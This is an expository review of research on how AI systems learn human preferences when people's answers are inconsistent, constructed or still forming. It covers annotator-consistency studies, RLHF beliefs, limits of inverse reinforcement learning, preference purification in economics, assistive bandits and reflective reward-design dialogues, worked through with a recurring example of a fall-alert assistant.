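Ghafouri and colleagues argue that researchers should find out whether an answer reflects a preference before deciding how to combine it with other people's answers. They sort annotations into four categories. Their examples come from PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot replies. Each example shows one person's scores for the same exchange on different occasions.

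| Category | Example | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: no preference behind the answer | A polite reply to "Hello" scored 10, 50 and 100 | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference: formed from whatever seemed important at the time | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 | Ask in a better way and interpret with caution |
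| Measurement artefact: the rating process failed | A reply that only repeated the user's words scored 47 and 1 | Fix the task or screen the annotators |
| Genuine preference: a real view, though perhaps an unsettled one | A reply agreeing with a political statement scored 63 and 85 | Train on it |

Ghafouri and colleagues propose telling the categories apart by asking the same question again later, rewording it, reordering the options, and checking whether the person takes a similar position on related questions. An answer that changes over time suggests a non-attitude, and one that changes with the wording suggests a constructed preference.

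The researchers found 44 cases in PRISM where a person gave identical exchanges scores that differed by at least 15 points out of 100. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artefacts and one as a genuine preference. These counts can't be used to estimate how common non-attitudes are, because the researchers looked only at people who had contradicted themselves. They also based the classification largely on subject matter. For example, they classified every inconsistent rating of a greeting as a non-attitude because a greeting seemed to give no basis for a preference. They acknowledge that a non-attitude and a very unstable constructed preference could produce identical scores.

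The wording test used PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were. For pairs of prompts that the researchers considered equivalent, 17% of ratings differed by more than 30 points. In one pair, about how to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems, one annotator scored one version 100 and the other 0.

The two versions may not have been equivalent, however. One mentioned rapidly increasing reactivity and ignoring alarms, while the other mentioned maximising power. People rated the first about 15 points more harmful on average, so many of them may have seen a real difference. On a pair about finding security flaws in an app, the averages were only a point apart, yet 22% of annotators scored the two versions more than 30 points apart. That is better evidence of instability, because the annotators didn't agree on which version was worse.

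### The labels that flipped

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that filtering out the more inconsistent annotators flipped the majority harm label for 18.6% of prompts in PluriHarms. Nobody in PluriHarms rated the same prompt twice, so the researchers had to measure inconsistency in another way. The result therefore doesn't show that nearly a fifth of the labels depended on people who would change their answers if asked again.

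They grouped the prompts into themes, such as privacy and self-harm, and calculated how much each annotator's ratings varied within a theme. They divided this by how much her ratings varied across random sets of prompts she had rated. A ratio well below 1 means she rated prompts on the same theme similarly. The researchers take a ratio near 1 as a sign of weak or absent preferences.

Different prompts on one theme can deserve different ratings, though. A rater may think it harmless to ask where a chief executive went to college but very harmful to ask how to track an ex-partner's phone. Her privacy ratings will then vary a lot, and she will look inconsistent by this measure even though the distinction is sensible.

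To count the flips, the researchers repeatedly drew five annotators and took a majority vote on whether each prompt scored above 50 for harm. Drawing only from the more consistent half of annotators, rather than from everyone, changed the label for 17 prompts, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it for 11. If the 18.6% combines both counts, filtering out the less consistent half changed only about 11% of labels.

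The more consistent half of annotators rated prompts as 13 points more harmful on average. Filtering out the less consistent half would therefore make the labels stricter, raising the overall average by about half as much because the halves are the same size. The stricter labels aren't necessarily right, since strict annotators may look consistent partly because ratings near 100 have little room to vary. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

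### What an inconsistent answer is evidence of

A weak preference also produces inconsistent answers. Suppose Ana would choose "alert at once" on 75% of occasions. If asked twice, she would contradict herself 37.5% of the time (2 × 0.75 × 0.25), compared with 50% if she had no preference and picked at random. If these two possibilities were equally likely at first, a single contradiction would raise the probability that she has no preference from 50% to only 57%. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that a 75% preference is real and that training on it can be reasonable. They are concerned that a standard noise model treats it the same way as an answer with no view behind it, or one that depends on which option came first.

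Consistent ratings can also mislead. One annotator may always take "helpful" to mean informative while another always takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Both would give the same ratings if asked again, but averaging those ratings would mix answers to two different questions. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviews and comparisons between groups to find such cases.

In the kidney study, the participants with the steadiest answers relied on the fewest features. Someone who looks only at the number of children, for example, will rarely contradict herself. These participants also said they weighed more features than their choices suggested. A company that kept only consistent annotators might therefore favour people with simple rules over people who try to weigh everything.

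Repeating some questions is still worthwhile, mainly because it is cheap. At 50 cents a rating, repeating 5% of a 10,000-rating task adds $250 to a $5,000 bill. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest leaving at least 20 other items before a repeat, so that people are less likely to remember their first answer. They also suggest letting annotators say they are unsure. Companies can't easily screen out inconsistent annotators in advance, because age, education, politics and personality hardly predicted who would be inconsistent.

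### Beliefs about what the system can do

People may also change their answers because they have learned something about the AI system. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one away from it. The short road is better only if the car drives well. An annotator's choice therefore depends partly on how well she thinks the car drives, but standard RLHF treats the whole choice as evidence of what she values.

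Dandekar and colleagues tested this with three groups of 46 people. One group watched a simulated car drive safely, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and the third saw no video. Everyone then compared pairs of clips in which the car drove legally, but faster in one and more cautiously in the other. People who had seen the crash favoured caution more than people who had seen the safe driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from the third. The analysis also used only the answers that participants gave with extreme confidence, so this is moderate evidence at best.

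Mistaken beliefs about how an agent will behave can lead to worse training. In a simulation, an agent had to reach a goal on a grid with cliffs, and the researchers generated preferences from different assumptions about how often it would take a random step. When the agent never took random steps, training on preferences that correctly assumed this gave an average return of 7.92, compared with 3.47 for preferences that assumed a random step half the time. The most accurate belief usually gave the best results, but when the agent took random steps 10% of the time, it worked better to assume none.

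Ana might want the assistant to alert the family at once until she learns that it sometimes mistakes her father sitting down heavily for a fall. Then she might want it to ask him first. She cares about his safety and privacy as much as before, but her first answer rested on a false belief, so averaging the two would be a mistake. Dandekar and colleagues recommend telling annotators about a system's known limits and showing them its latest behaviour as training goes on. Someone still has to choose which clips to show, and clips of a few crashes could make people too cautious about a car that rarely crashes. The answers also go out of date, because if an update stops the false alarms, the data will still contain Ana's request to ask first, which was about the earlier version.

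## Can inverse reinforcement learning recover values that are still being formed?

Ana's answers can change even if the assistant never misreads a fall. Suppose that in week one the assistant repeatedly asks her whether to alert the relatives at once or ask her father first, always after questions about injuries. She picks "alert at once" 80% of the time. In week four it asks just as many times, but after questions about privacy, and she picks "alert at once" 30% of the time. To use IRL, a designer has to turn these answers into a reward difference between the two options, and the result depends on what the designer assumes about Ana.

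### One set of answers, three results

A designer who thinks Ana has a fixed preference and reports it noisily will pool her answers from both weeks. She said "alert" 55% of the time overall, so the best-fitting difference, with β set to 1, is ln(0.55/0.45), or +0.20. By this estimate, the assistant should alert the relatives, but the margin is small.

Another designer may think Ana was learning what she wanted, so week four is the better guide. The difference is then ln(0.3/0.7), or −0.85, and the assistant should ask her father first.

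Ana may instead have constructed her answers from whatever the questions brought to mind. In that case, the difference is ln(0.8/0.2), or +1.39, after talk of injuries and −0.85 after talk of privacy. No single number describes her, and her answers don't show which one the assistant should use when her father falls.

More answers of the same kind wouldn't help to choose between learning and construction, because both models use one rate for week one and another for week four, and so fit equally well. The noise model fits worse because it has a single rate. With 20 answers in each week, the observed split is about 200 times as probable under the two-rate models as under a constant 55%. But this comparison assumes that Ana's errors are independent. If something distorted a whole week of answers, such as Ana being half asleep in week four, a fixed preference could also explain the data.

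The topic and the week changed together, so a designer would have to ask Ana after each topic in both weeks to separate their effects. The table shows how often we would expect her to say "alert at once" under each explanation.

| Explanation | Week 1, injuries | Week 1, privacy | Week 4, injuries | Week 4, privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed preference with independent errors | 55% | 55% | 55% | 55% |
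| Learning | 80% | 80% | 30% | 30% |
| Construction each time | 80% | 30% | 80% | 30% |
| Construction at first, then a settled view | 80% | 30% | 30% | 30% |

The original answers fill only the week 1 injuries column and the week 4 privacy column, where the bottom three rows agree.

If Ana hears about injuries in the morning and privacy in the afternoon, her morning answer may set a precedent for her afternoon answer, as first answers did in the pricing experiments of Ariely and colleagues. Even without this effect, if her answers match the "construction each time" row, the designer knows that the topic affects her answers but still has no reason to prefer those given under one topic.

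### Correcting for known biases

One response is to model people's mistakes in more detail. Someone may smoke every day but wish she didn't. A Boltzmann model that treats each cigarette as a noisy sign of what she values will predict her behaviour well but get her values wrong. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) therefore infer a person's preferences together with her false beliefs and her impatience.

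One model of impatience is hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward d days away counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its full value. If k is 1, $110 tomorrow is worth $55 today, so a person offered $100 now or $110 tomorrow takes the $100. If the same two sums are 30 and 31 days away, the $100 is worth $3.23 and the $110 is worth $3.44, so she plans to wait for the larger sum. When day 30 arrives, she changes her mind and takes the $100.

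Some people foresee that they will be tempted and others don't. In a simulated town, an agent without this foresight sets off for a vegetarian café by the shortest route, passes a donut shop and goes in. An agent with foresight takes a longer route to avoid the shop. Evans and colleagues defined a large set of possible agents with different preferences, beliefs, discount rates and noise levels, then calculated how probable each was given the route they observed.

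These calculations can contradict a simple count of choices. One agent ate at a donut chain on two of three trips and took the long way to the café on the other. The model gave a 59% probability that the agent preferred the café. If the model leaves out time inconsistency, the same trips imply a preference for donuts, and the café visit has to be explained as noise.

Evans and colleagues showed the three trips to 50 people, and 54% of them thought the agent preferred the café. The margin of error was seven points, so people may have been evenly divided. This is modest support for the model, but it suggests that people don't simply assume that someone likes best whatever she chooses most. In another experiment, 120 people knew that the agent had good information and had gone to the café before. They rated giving in to temptation, or avoiding it, as the best explanation of the routes. Evans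 and colleagues tested the model only against human judgements, and they named finding another standard as a priority.

A designer could try the same approach with Ana by treating the preceding topic as a bias. Suppose her true reward difference is R, talk of injuries adds b to it, and talk of privacy subtracts b. Then R + b = 1.39 and R − b = −0.85, which gives R = 0.27 and b = 1.12. Since R is positive, the assistant should alert the relatives.

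But this estimate depends on the assumption that the two topics distort Ana's answers equally. If the talk of injuries only reminded her of relevant facts, and all of the distortion came from the talk of privacy, then R is 1.39. If all of the distortion came from the talk of injuries instead, R is −0.85. All three values fit her answers perfectly.

### Why behaviour alone cannot separate wants from mistakes

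Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that this problem is general. They describe a person as a reward function R and a planner p that turns the reward function into behaviour. The planner includes all of the person's reasoning skill and biases. A pair (p, R) is compatible with the person if p(R) is exactly how she behaves.

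Even if an observer already knows what a person would do in every situation, for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour when given that reward function. The proof is that one possible planner produces the observed behaviour whatever reward function it receives.

Ordinary IRL has milder ambiguities. Doubling every reward changes no ranking, and an observer can resolve much of the remaining doubt by watching an optimal agent in enough different environments. The ambiguity Armstrong and Mindermann describe remains even when the observer already knows everything the person would do, so further watching can't help. They also show that, whatever policy an AI system follows, some reward function that fits the person's behaviour makes the loss at least half the largest possible loss.

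Scientists often choose among hypotheses that fit the data by preferring the simplest, a principle called Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would produce the planner and the reward function. The following explanations of Ana are all extremely simple by this measure:

- Ana wants nothing, and her planner just produces whatever she does.
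- In every situation Ana wants to do exactly what she does, and she always succeeds.
- In every situation Ana wants to avoid doing what she does, and she always fails.

Any explanation has to contain enough information to reproduce Ana's behaviour. These contain hardly anything else, so no explanation can be much shorter.

A preference for simple explanations also can't rule out an explanation that reverses Ana's values. Suppose the sensible explanation is that she values her father's safety and pursues it with some biases. A second explanation reverses both the reward function, so that she values his being hurt, and the planner, so that it pursues the lowest reward. The two reversals cancel out, so the second explanation predicts the same behaviour, and writing it as a program takes barely more code.

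The proof depends on using a reasonable programming language, because someone could invent a language in which the sensible explanation has the shortest program. Armstrong and Mindermann also believe, but do not prove, that a sensible explanation is much more complex than the absurd ones. Their main reason is that it would have to record human biases in great detail, including why irrelevant numbers seem to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

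A designer can rule out an absurd explanation, such as the reversed version of Ana, by assuming that people are usually better than chance at getting what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann would agree that nobody would take such explanations seriously, since people do work out one another's wishes and often reach the same conclusions. From this they infer that people share "normative assumptions", which are beliefs about which wants are likely and what counts as roughly rational. IRL needs such assumptions too, and it cannot get them from observation.

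Fairly modest assumptions are sometimes enough to infer people's preferences from their decisions. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) considers people who make yes-or-no decisions with incomplete information, and whose preferences are a trade-off between two kinds of mistake. Suppose Ana hears a thud over the assistant's microphone and has to decide whether to alert her brother that her father may have fallen. If she does so whenever the chance of a real fall is above 20%, she is treating a missed fall as four times as bad as a false alarm, because 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 × 1. If she always knew whether her father had fallen, she would make neither mistake, and we couldn't infer the trade-off from her decisions. The paper finds that more uncertain decisions make preferences easier to identify, in some cases even when the person decides suboptimally.

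This method finds Ana's threshold, but the threshold may depend on the conversation. After a conversation about privacy, she might alert her brother only when the chance of a fall is above 50%, which would imply that she considers the two mistakes equally bad. The designer would then have two precise trade-offs and still not know which one to use.

Armstrong and Mindermann considered asking people which of their answers were mistakes, but were not hopeful, because people's judgements of their own values can change with the order of the questions. They also cite experiments in which Slovic and the psychologist Amos Tversky argued for one answer to a puzzle about gambles, and some participants changed their minds about which answer was rational. If the assistant asks Ana which of her answers were mistakes right after talking about injuries, she may well pick the ones about privacy.

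### The same dispute in economics

Economists have long argued about this problem because they often use people's choices to judge which policies would make those people better off. When the choices are inconsistent, many behavioural economists treat some of them as mistakes and try to reconstruct what the person would have chosen with better reasoning. This approach is called preference purification.

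Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, argue that this approach pictures a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell, and they see no psychological basis for such an agent. One of their examples is an experiment in which students valued coffee mugs. The median value was $3.12 among students who chose between a mug and various sums of money, and $7.12 among students who were given a mug and asked whether they would sell it for the same sums. Both groups faced the same outcomes, so it seems irrational for the values to differ so much, but the difference doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

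The problem also arises with familiar goods. In another study they describe, workers chose from familiar snacks to be delivered a week later. Those who chose in the late afternoon, when most people are hungrier, were more likely to pick something unhealthy, such as a Mars bar, than those who chose after lunch. Their hunger when choosing was no reason to want a different snack a week later, but it doesn't follow that a healthier snack, such as an apple, was the right choice.

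Infante and colleagues accept that some mistakes are uncontroversial. For example, people often pay more than they need to for the same energy because the tariffs are confusing. Price gives a way to rank the tariffs that doesn't depend on how they were presented. Ana's assistant has no similar independent way to compare safety with privacy.

*The Econ within or the Econ above* defends preference purification, arguing that it doesn't need an inner agent if economists appeal to structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together, rather than to how well she reasons. This avoids the implausible psychology. But consistency alone won't settle Ana's case, because she would be consistent whether she always alerted the relatives or always asked first.

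*Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008) makes no claims about hidden preferences. In its framework, option x is unambiguously chosen over option y if the person never picks y when x is available. The paper uses the term "ancillary condition" for anything about the situation that may affect the choice but should not affect a planner's evaluation of it, such as an arbitrary number the person has just seen.

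Suppose we treat the preceding topic as an ancillary condition and look at Ana's usual answer after each topic. She picks "alert at once" after talk of injuries and "ask him first" after talk of privacy, so neither is unambiguously chosen over the other. If she never picks "never alert anybody" after either topic, both of the other options rank above it. An IRL system could similarly report only the rankings that hold in every context. Such a report would be reliable, but it would leave out the question Ana most needs to settle, which is whether to alert at once or ask him first.

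Bernheim and Rangel let analysts shrink this gap by leaving out some choices, such as those people made while confused or manipulated, but it is difficult to decide which ones to leave out. They give the example of someone who prefers one option in advance and another when the moment comes. Her earlier choice may be better because she was not yet tempted, or her later one may be better because she did not fully appreciate the reward until then. They conclude that "choice patterns alone cannot resolve that controversy". Armstrong and Mindermann later proved a very similar result about reward functions.

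### Helping someone who is still learning

So far the person's reward function has stayed fixed, and only her mistakes have varied. Ana could also still be finding out what she likes. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies a robot that helps someone in this position.

A multi-armed bandit is like a row of slot machines with unknown payout rates. In each round the person asks for a machine, the robot decides which one to play, and the person sees the payout. The robot sees only her requests, so it has to work out which machine is best while she is still learning that herself.

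If the person already knew which machine was best and only occasionally made mistakes, the robot could simply play the machine she had requested most often, and its expected total loss would stay finite however long the game went on.

With a learner, the same strategy can fail permanently. Suppose Ana knows that asking her father first works out well half the time, but doesn't know that alerting the relatives would work out well 70% of the time. She tries alerting once, and her brother panics and drives over for nothing. Asking first now looks better to her, so she requests it every time. The assistant counts her requests and does as she asks. She never sees alerting go well, and every request makes the assistant more confident that she prefers asking first. Chan and colleagues prove that a robot and a learner can get stuck like this in some games, however long they play. A learner's early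 mistake can cause later ones, so it may not average out over time as ordinary noise does.

The robot can prevent this by occasionally playing each machine regardless of what the person requests, and doing so less often over time. If the person most often picks whichever machine has paid best so far, they eventually settle on the best machine together.

Chan and colleagues tested five kinds of simulated learner on four machines over 50 rounds, with each payout either 1 or 0. One learner asked for the best machine so far in 90% of rounds and a random one in the rest. A robot that correctly modelled her learning increased her total payout by 2.13 on average. A robot that assumed she already knew the best machine reduced it by 3.95. That assumption left four of the five kinds of learner worse off than with no help.

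The learner who gained most from the right kind of help wasn't especially good at learning. She followed a rule called win-stay-lose-shift, keeping a machine after a payout and switching after a failure, so alone she would never settle on the best machine. But the robot could infer from each request whether the last round had paid, so it could do the learning for her. With its help, she did nearly as well as the best unassisted learner. Choices that clearly reflect recent experience may therefore be more useful to an assistant than good choices.

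These learners were simple computer programs, and Chan and colleagues leave testing more realistic models of people to future work. A wrong theory of how someone learns could also do harm. When the robot had been trained to help a win-stay-lose-shift learner, it slightly reduced the payout of the learner who asked for the best machine so far. Experimenting with slot machines also carries little risk, whereas Ana's assistant would have to experiment with how her family responds when her father falls.

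### What an observer can learn from a learner

Many systems can only observe what people do. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) ask what an observer can infer from the actions of someone who is learning, if it can't see her rewards or choose for her. Their example is a service that recommends films to a user who tries several genres before finding that she likes thrillers most.

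The answer depends on how the person learns. The person may be a no-regret learner, whose average loss per round, compared with always taking the best action, shrinks towards zero. An observer can then find the learner's best action by assuming it is the one she took last. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the observer's total loss from acting on this assumption is at most one unit more than the learner's own.

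But the observer can't learn how much better that action is. Suppose Ana always asks her father first. This is optimal if asking first is worth 1 and everything else is worth 0, but it is also optimal if every option is worth the same. Her behaviour is identical in both cases, so any estimate of the reward sizes will be badly wrong in at least one of them, however long the observer watches.

The sizes matter when circumstances change. If the microphone broke and the assistant could no longer ask Ana's father anything, it would need to know how she ranks the remaining options. To decide whether to give up asking first for a faster response, it would also need to know how strongly she prefers asking first.

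Abdel Sadek and colleagues get better results for a person whose choices come to follow the Boltzmann formula. She keeps choosing inferior options sometimes, and she chooses the worst ones least. An observer can use how often she chose each action a:

R(a) = (1/β) × (ln p(a) − the average of ln p over all actions)

where p(a) is the share of the time she chose it. This version fixes the rewards so that they add up to zero, since only their differences count. If Ana chose three options 60%, 30% and 10% of the time and β is 1, the estimates are 0.83, 0.14 and −0.96. The average error goes to zero over time, provided that her own estimates improve fast enough. So it can be easier to learn the sizes of someone's preferences if she goes on making mistakes.

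The guarantee requires the observer to know β, and it starts only once the person has tried every action. Abdel Sadek and colleagues conjecture, but don't prove, that an observer of this kind of learner can match her best action or her choice probabilities with similar guarantees.

The method also averages over all of a person's choices, including the early ones. With Ana's answers from weeks one and four, it gives +0.20, the same as the noise model. If she answered eight more batches of the same size and chose "alert at once" 30% of the time in each, her overall share would be 35% and the estimate would be −0.62. The estimate approaches −0.85 only as the later answers increasingly outnumber the early ones, so the guarantee is of little use for a decision Ana has to make this month.

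Both theories assume that the person is learning about a reward function that existed from the start. In Chan and colleagues' work the payout rates never change, and in Abdel Sadek and colleagues' work the learner's estimates approach a true reward function. This assumption is reasonable for films, because the user feels bored or excited regardless of what she expected. It is less clear what would correct Ana's view of the fall rule, since she will rarely see it in use.

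Settled behaviour is also weak evidence that the reward existed before the behaviour settled. In the auctions of Ariely and colleagues, an arbitrary starting number shaped people's bids. An observer who saw only one group might reasonably have concluded that its members had discovered what the unpleasant sound was worth to them.

### Preferences built from reasons

A model of constructed preferences needs some part that stays the same, or the system would have nothing to learn. Dietrich and List suggest one in *Where do preferences come from?* (2013). They hold that a person's preferences depend on which properties of the options are motivationally salient to her, and may change when new properties become salient. In *A reason-based theory of rational choice* (2013), they add a weighing relation, which ranks combinations of properties. To compare two options, the person applies this relation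 only to the properties that currently motivate her.

Decision analysts already describe options as lists of properties in multi-attribute utility theory, and the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz regards the two approaches as similar. In Ana's case, it matters that only some properties motivate her at a given time.

Suppose "alert at once" gets help quickly and "ask him first" respects her father's privacy. Ana's weighing relation ranks having either property above having neither. She picks "alert at once" if only quick help motivates her, and "ask him first" if only privacy does, because in each case she is comparing an option that has the motivating property with one that doesn't. Her preference can therefore reverse without any error or any change in her weighing relation.

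This gives an IRL system something more stable to learn, namely which properties matter to Ana. It could use them to predict her answers about new options. For example, the assistant could ask her father first and alert the relatives only if he doesn't reply within a minute. If Ana considers this both quick and private enough, she should like it after either set of questions. The system might therefore find an acceptable rule without deciding which of her earlier answers was right.

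Where no such rule exists, the system has to know how she ranks quick help against privacy. Her answers may not reveal this, because she may never have considered the two together. Putting numbers on the properties, which goes a step beyond the original model, shows how much is missing. Suppose the reward of an option is the sum of the weights of its salient properties. Several accounts of what was salient fit Ana's +1.39 and −0.85:

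| Salient after talk of injuries | Salient after talk of privacy | Weight of quick help | Weight of privacy | Reward difference with both salient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick help only | Privacy only | 1.39 | 0.85 | +0.54 |
| Both | Privacy only | 2.24 | 0.85 | +1.39 |
| Quick help only | Both | 1.39 | 2.24 | −0.85 |

If Ana had both properties in mind, she would say "alert at once" 63%, 80% or 30% of the time, depending on which account is true. The designer could learn more by asking her questions that mention both concerns, or by varying the options so that each property appears with and without the other. Asking her what she was thinking about might also help, though participants in the kidney study reported weighing more features than their choices suggested.

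*Reason-based choice and context-dependence* (2015), also by Dietrich and List, brings context into the model in another way. Salient properties can describe how an option relates to the situation, as well as the option itself. If "never alert" is on the list, "ask him first" becomes a compromise, and Ana may care about that. A system that recorded only what each option does would miss this property.

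The model is less convincing where people see all the relevant properties and still weigh them differently. In the experiments of Lichtenstein and Slovic, every student could see the odds and the prizes, but the prizes counted for more when the students named a price. In Dietrich and List's model, a property either motivates the person or doesn't, so it is harder to describe a change in how much the property matters. They could treat naming a price as part of the context, but then the system would have more to learn for each way of asking. Ana may also have no settled ranking of quick help against privacy. If so, she will have to construct the weighing relation too, and her past choices won't reveal it.

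Even with a complete and accurate model of this kind, the designer would still have to choose which properties Ana should have in mind when she gives the answer that counts. The list of possible properties has no obvious end, so including all of them would be hard, even if it seems fair. A screen that shows safety and privacy side by side still leaves out the brother who would have to drive over at two in the morning, and Ana might care about that as soon as someone mentioned it.

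## Can an AI system help a person form a preference without choosing it for them?

If Ana has no settled way of weighing her father's safety against his privacy, the assistant could help her work one out, since more careful questioning won't uncover one. Its set-up questions already do this, but badly, because whichever topic comes first strongly influences her answer.

### Rules for building a preference

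Payne, Bettman and Schkade (1999), in *Measuring Constructed Preferences*, compare measuring preferences to architecture rather than archaeology. On this view, whoever asks the questions helps build the preference rather than uncovering one that already existed. Simon (2008) also credits the comparison to a 1993 article by Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic.

Payne and colleagues propose a "building code", a set of guidelines for reducing faults in the preferences people construct. They add that the right guidelines depend on whether the purpose is prediction or design. To predict which button Ana would press at two in the morning, for example, a researcher might question her when she is tired and in a hurry. If the researcher is designing a rule that Ana will live with for years, it makes more sense to give her time and the relevant facts.

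One fault is that people overvalue whatever they consider first. The Environmental Law Institute's *Stated Preference* (2000) summarises a study in which Payne and Schkade asked people how much they would pay for five environmental programmes: making the Grand Canyon's air clearer, protecting migratory birds, protecting salmon, preventing oil spills, and returning the red wolf to the Great Smoky Mountains. Everyone read about all five before pricing any of them, then priced them in a random order.

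People named a much higher price for a programme when it came first than when it came later. Economists can explain part of this, since someone who has just promised money for salmon has less left for wolves. But that doesn't explain why the totals also differed, because everyone eventually priced the same five programmes. People valued the oil spill programme most, and those who priced it first and the wolf second gave much higher figures for the other three than those who priced the same two in the reverse order.

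Telling people in advance that there were five programmes did not remove the effect. They apparently had to price something before they took the limits of their budget seriously. Payne therefore suggested having people value another item before the one that matters. This should lower the inflated price an item gets when it comes first, but the practice item could anchor every later price, as oil spills did.

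Another fault comes from the answer scale. People ranked oil spills highest however the researchers asked, and their ratings of the programmes reflected this ranking better than their dollar amounts did. Payne suggested that researchers might collect attitudes and convert them to dollars separately. This fits the earlier finding that people's dislike of a noise was steadier than the price they put on it.

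Other researchers have tried to protect people from the influence of the options on offer. Carlson and Bond (2006) propose showing people the possible features of a product before any actual products. Someone buying a backpack would first see that the bottom can be leather, nylon or rubber, and might notice that she likes nylon. Carlson and Bond expect this reaction to make her later choice depend less on which other backpacks are on the shelf.

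*Toward an Improved Methodology to Construct and Reconcile Decision Analytic Preference Judgments* deals with the prominence effect, in which people give the most important feature more weight when they choose between options than when they work out trade-offs. When two managers of oyster habitats applied a more deliberative style of thinking to a real problem, their answers seemed free of the effect, but two people are too few to show that the method works.

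Ana would follow this advice by answering a practice question, reading the relevant considerations before she sees the three options, and taking time to decide how much privacy she would give up for faster help. Someone has to write the list of considerations, and a language model can now do that during the conversation.

### A dialogue that guesses at reasons

In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, Blair, Larson and Law (2025) present Interactive-Reflective Dialogue Alignment, a system that helps a person form a preference without choosing it for them. They start from the premise that people construct their preferences in unfamiliar situations, and that reflection helps them do so.

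In their first study, participants taught the system what they meant by "respectful" behaviour in a simple computer game. Four agents each own an orchard on a six-by-six grid scattered with apples and rubbish. Participants judged a blue agent that earns points for picking apples but nothing for collecting rubbish. The dialogue goes like this:

1. The system sorts a large pool of clips into groups of similar ones and shows the person the most typical clip from each group. She therefore sees different kinds of behaviour, including some she might not have thought of.
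2. For each clip, she says whether the agent acted respectfully and explains why.
3. A language model reads her explanations alongside text versions of the clips. It guesses which features she is relying on and lists others she could consider.
4. She replies to the guess and says whether the other features matter to her. If her view has changed, she can go back and judge the first clips again.
5. The language model estimates how she would judge clips from a second pool, and asks her about the one it is least certain of.

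In an example from *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2024), the language model guesses that the person mainly cares whether the agent stays in its own orchard. It suggests that she could also consider whether the agent picks up rubbish or steals apples.

To choose the clip for the last step, the system calculates

U = 1 − |p(respectful) − p(disrespectful)|

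from the probabilities that the language model gives to the two answers. If they are 0.9 and 0.1, U is 0.2. If they are 0.55 and 0.45, U is 0.9, so the system would ask about the second clip.

The finished reward function is a language model with the whole conversation in its prompt. It labels each new clip as respectful or disrespectful, which gives a reward of 1 or 0. The full procedure repeats until the person confirms that her view is stable and the remaining uncertainty is low. To save time in the studies, Blair and colleagues allowed at most one return to the first clips and one round of questions about uncertain ones.

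### How well the system predicted people's judgements

The dialogue took about 16 minutes on average. Each of the 21 participants then labelled 50 clips, and Blair and colleagues tested the system on 20 of those clips. They also ran a second study with nine people, in which a self-driving car must either stay on course or swerve, and each choice harms different people or animals.

The researchers compared the system with a version that used examples and explanations but no reflective dialogue. They also trained small neural networks on up to 30 labels per person, separately for each person or on everyone's labels together.

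| Method | Respectful behaviour, 21 people | Self-driving car, 9 people |
|---|---|---|
| Reflective dialogue | 68% | 65% |
| Examples and explanations only | 59% | 53% |
| Network trained on one person's labels | 59% | 79% |
| Network trained on everyone's labels | 48% | 77% |

The figures for the first study are balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on respectful and disrespectful clips so that guessing scores 50%. The reflective dialogue raised accuracy by 9 percentage points in the first study (p = 0.002) and 12 in the second (p = 0.05). With 20 test cases per person, either gain is roughly two more correct predictions per person. The second result is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 4 to 27 points.

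The dialogue system, given only four examples per person, did better than the networks in the first study, which were given 30. Participants had very different ideas of respect. They used 12 features in total, and only one pair of participants used exactly the same set. A network trained on their pooled labels did no better than guessing.

The networks did better in the second study, where people agreed more. Eight of the nine participants considered the number of casualties, and eight considered traffic rules. Even a network trained on one person's labels beat the dialogue by 14 points, although a different kind of network, trained on images of the scenarios, scored only 67%. So a reflective dialogue seems most useful when people's views differ and each person has time for only a few examples. Someone willing to label 30 dilemmas may be better off with an ordinary network.

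These studies were small, with participants from one university, and Blair and colleagues built the system on GPT-3.5, a language model now several generations old. A stronger model would probably make better predictions, but it might also be better at changing people's minds.

### Clarifying a view or supplying one

Participants labelled the test clips after the dialogue, so better predictions don't show that the system learned what they thought beforehand.

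Suppose a participant at first judges only whether the agent stays in its own orchard. The system suggests considering rubbish too, and she decides that it matters, which changes her answers on four of the 20 test clips she then labels. A model given the dialogue predicts all 20 answers correctly, while a model given only her orchard rule predicts 16. If she had labelled the same clips before the dialogue, the first model would have predicted 16 correctly and the second all 20.

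The same improvement would appear if she had always cared about rubbish and the suggestion only prompted her to mention it. The dialogue would then have clarified her view for the system without changing what she thought.

There is some evidence that reflection both changes people's preferences and helps them express the ones they already have. In interviews, participants said their idea of respect developed as they used the system, and Blair and colleagues identify five whose definitions changed after they saw the suggested alternatives. Seven of the 21 went back to judge the first clips again. In the self-driving car study, only one of the nine did so, yet the improvement was at least as large as in the respect study. Blair and colleagues conclude that reflection helps people communicate their preferences even when their opinions are fixed. That is plausible, but people can change their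 minds without going back, and a study of nine people is too small to settle the question.

The person's confidence isn't a good test either. Simon describes several theories in which people resolve a difficult decision by restructuring it until one option is better than the others. Someone who does this will feel sure at the end, so her saying that her view is stable doesn't show that she would have reached it with different suggestions.

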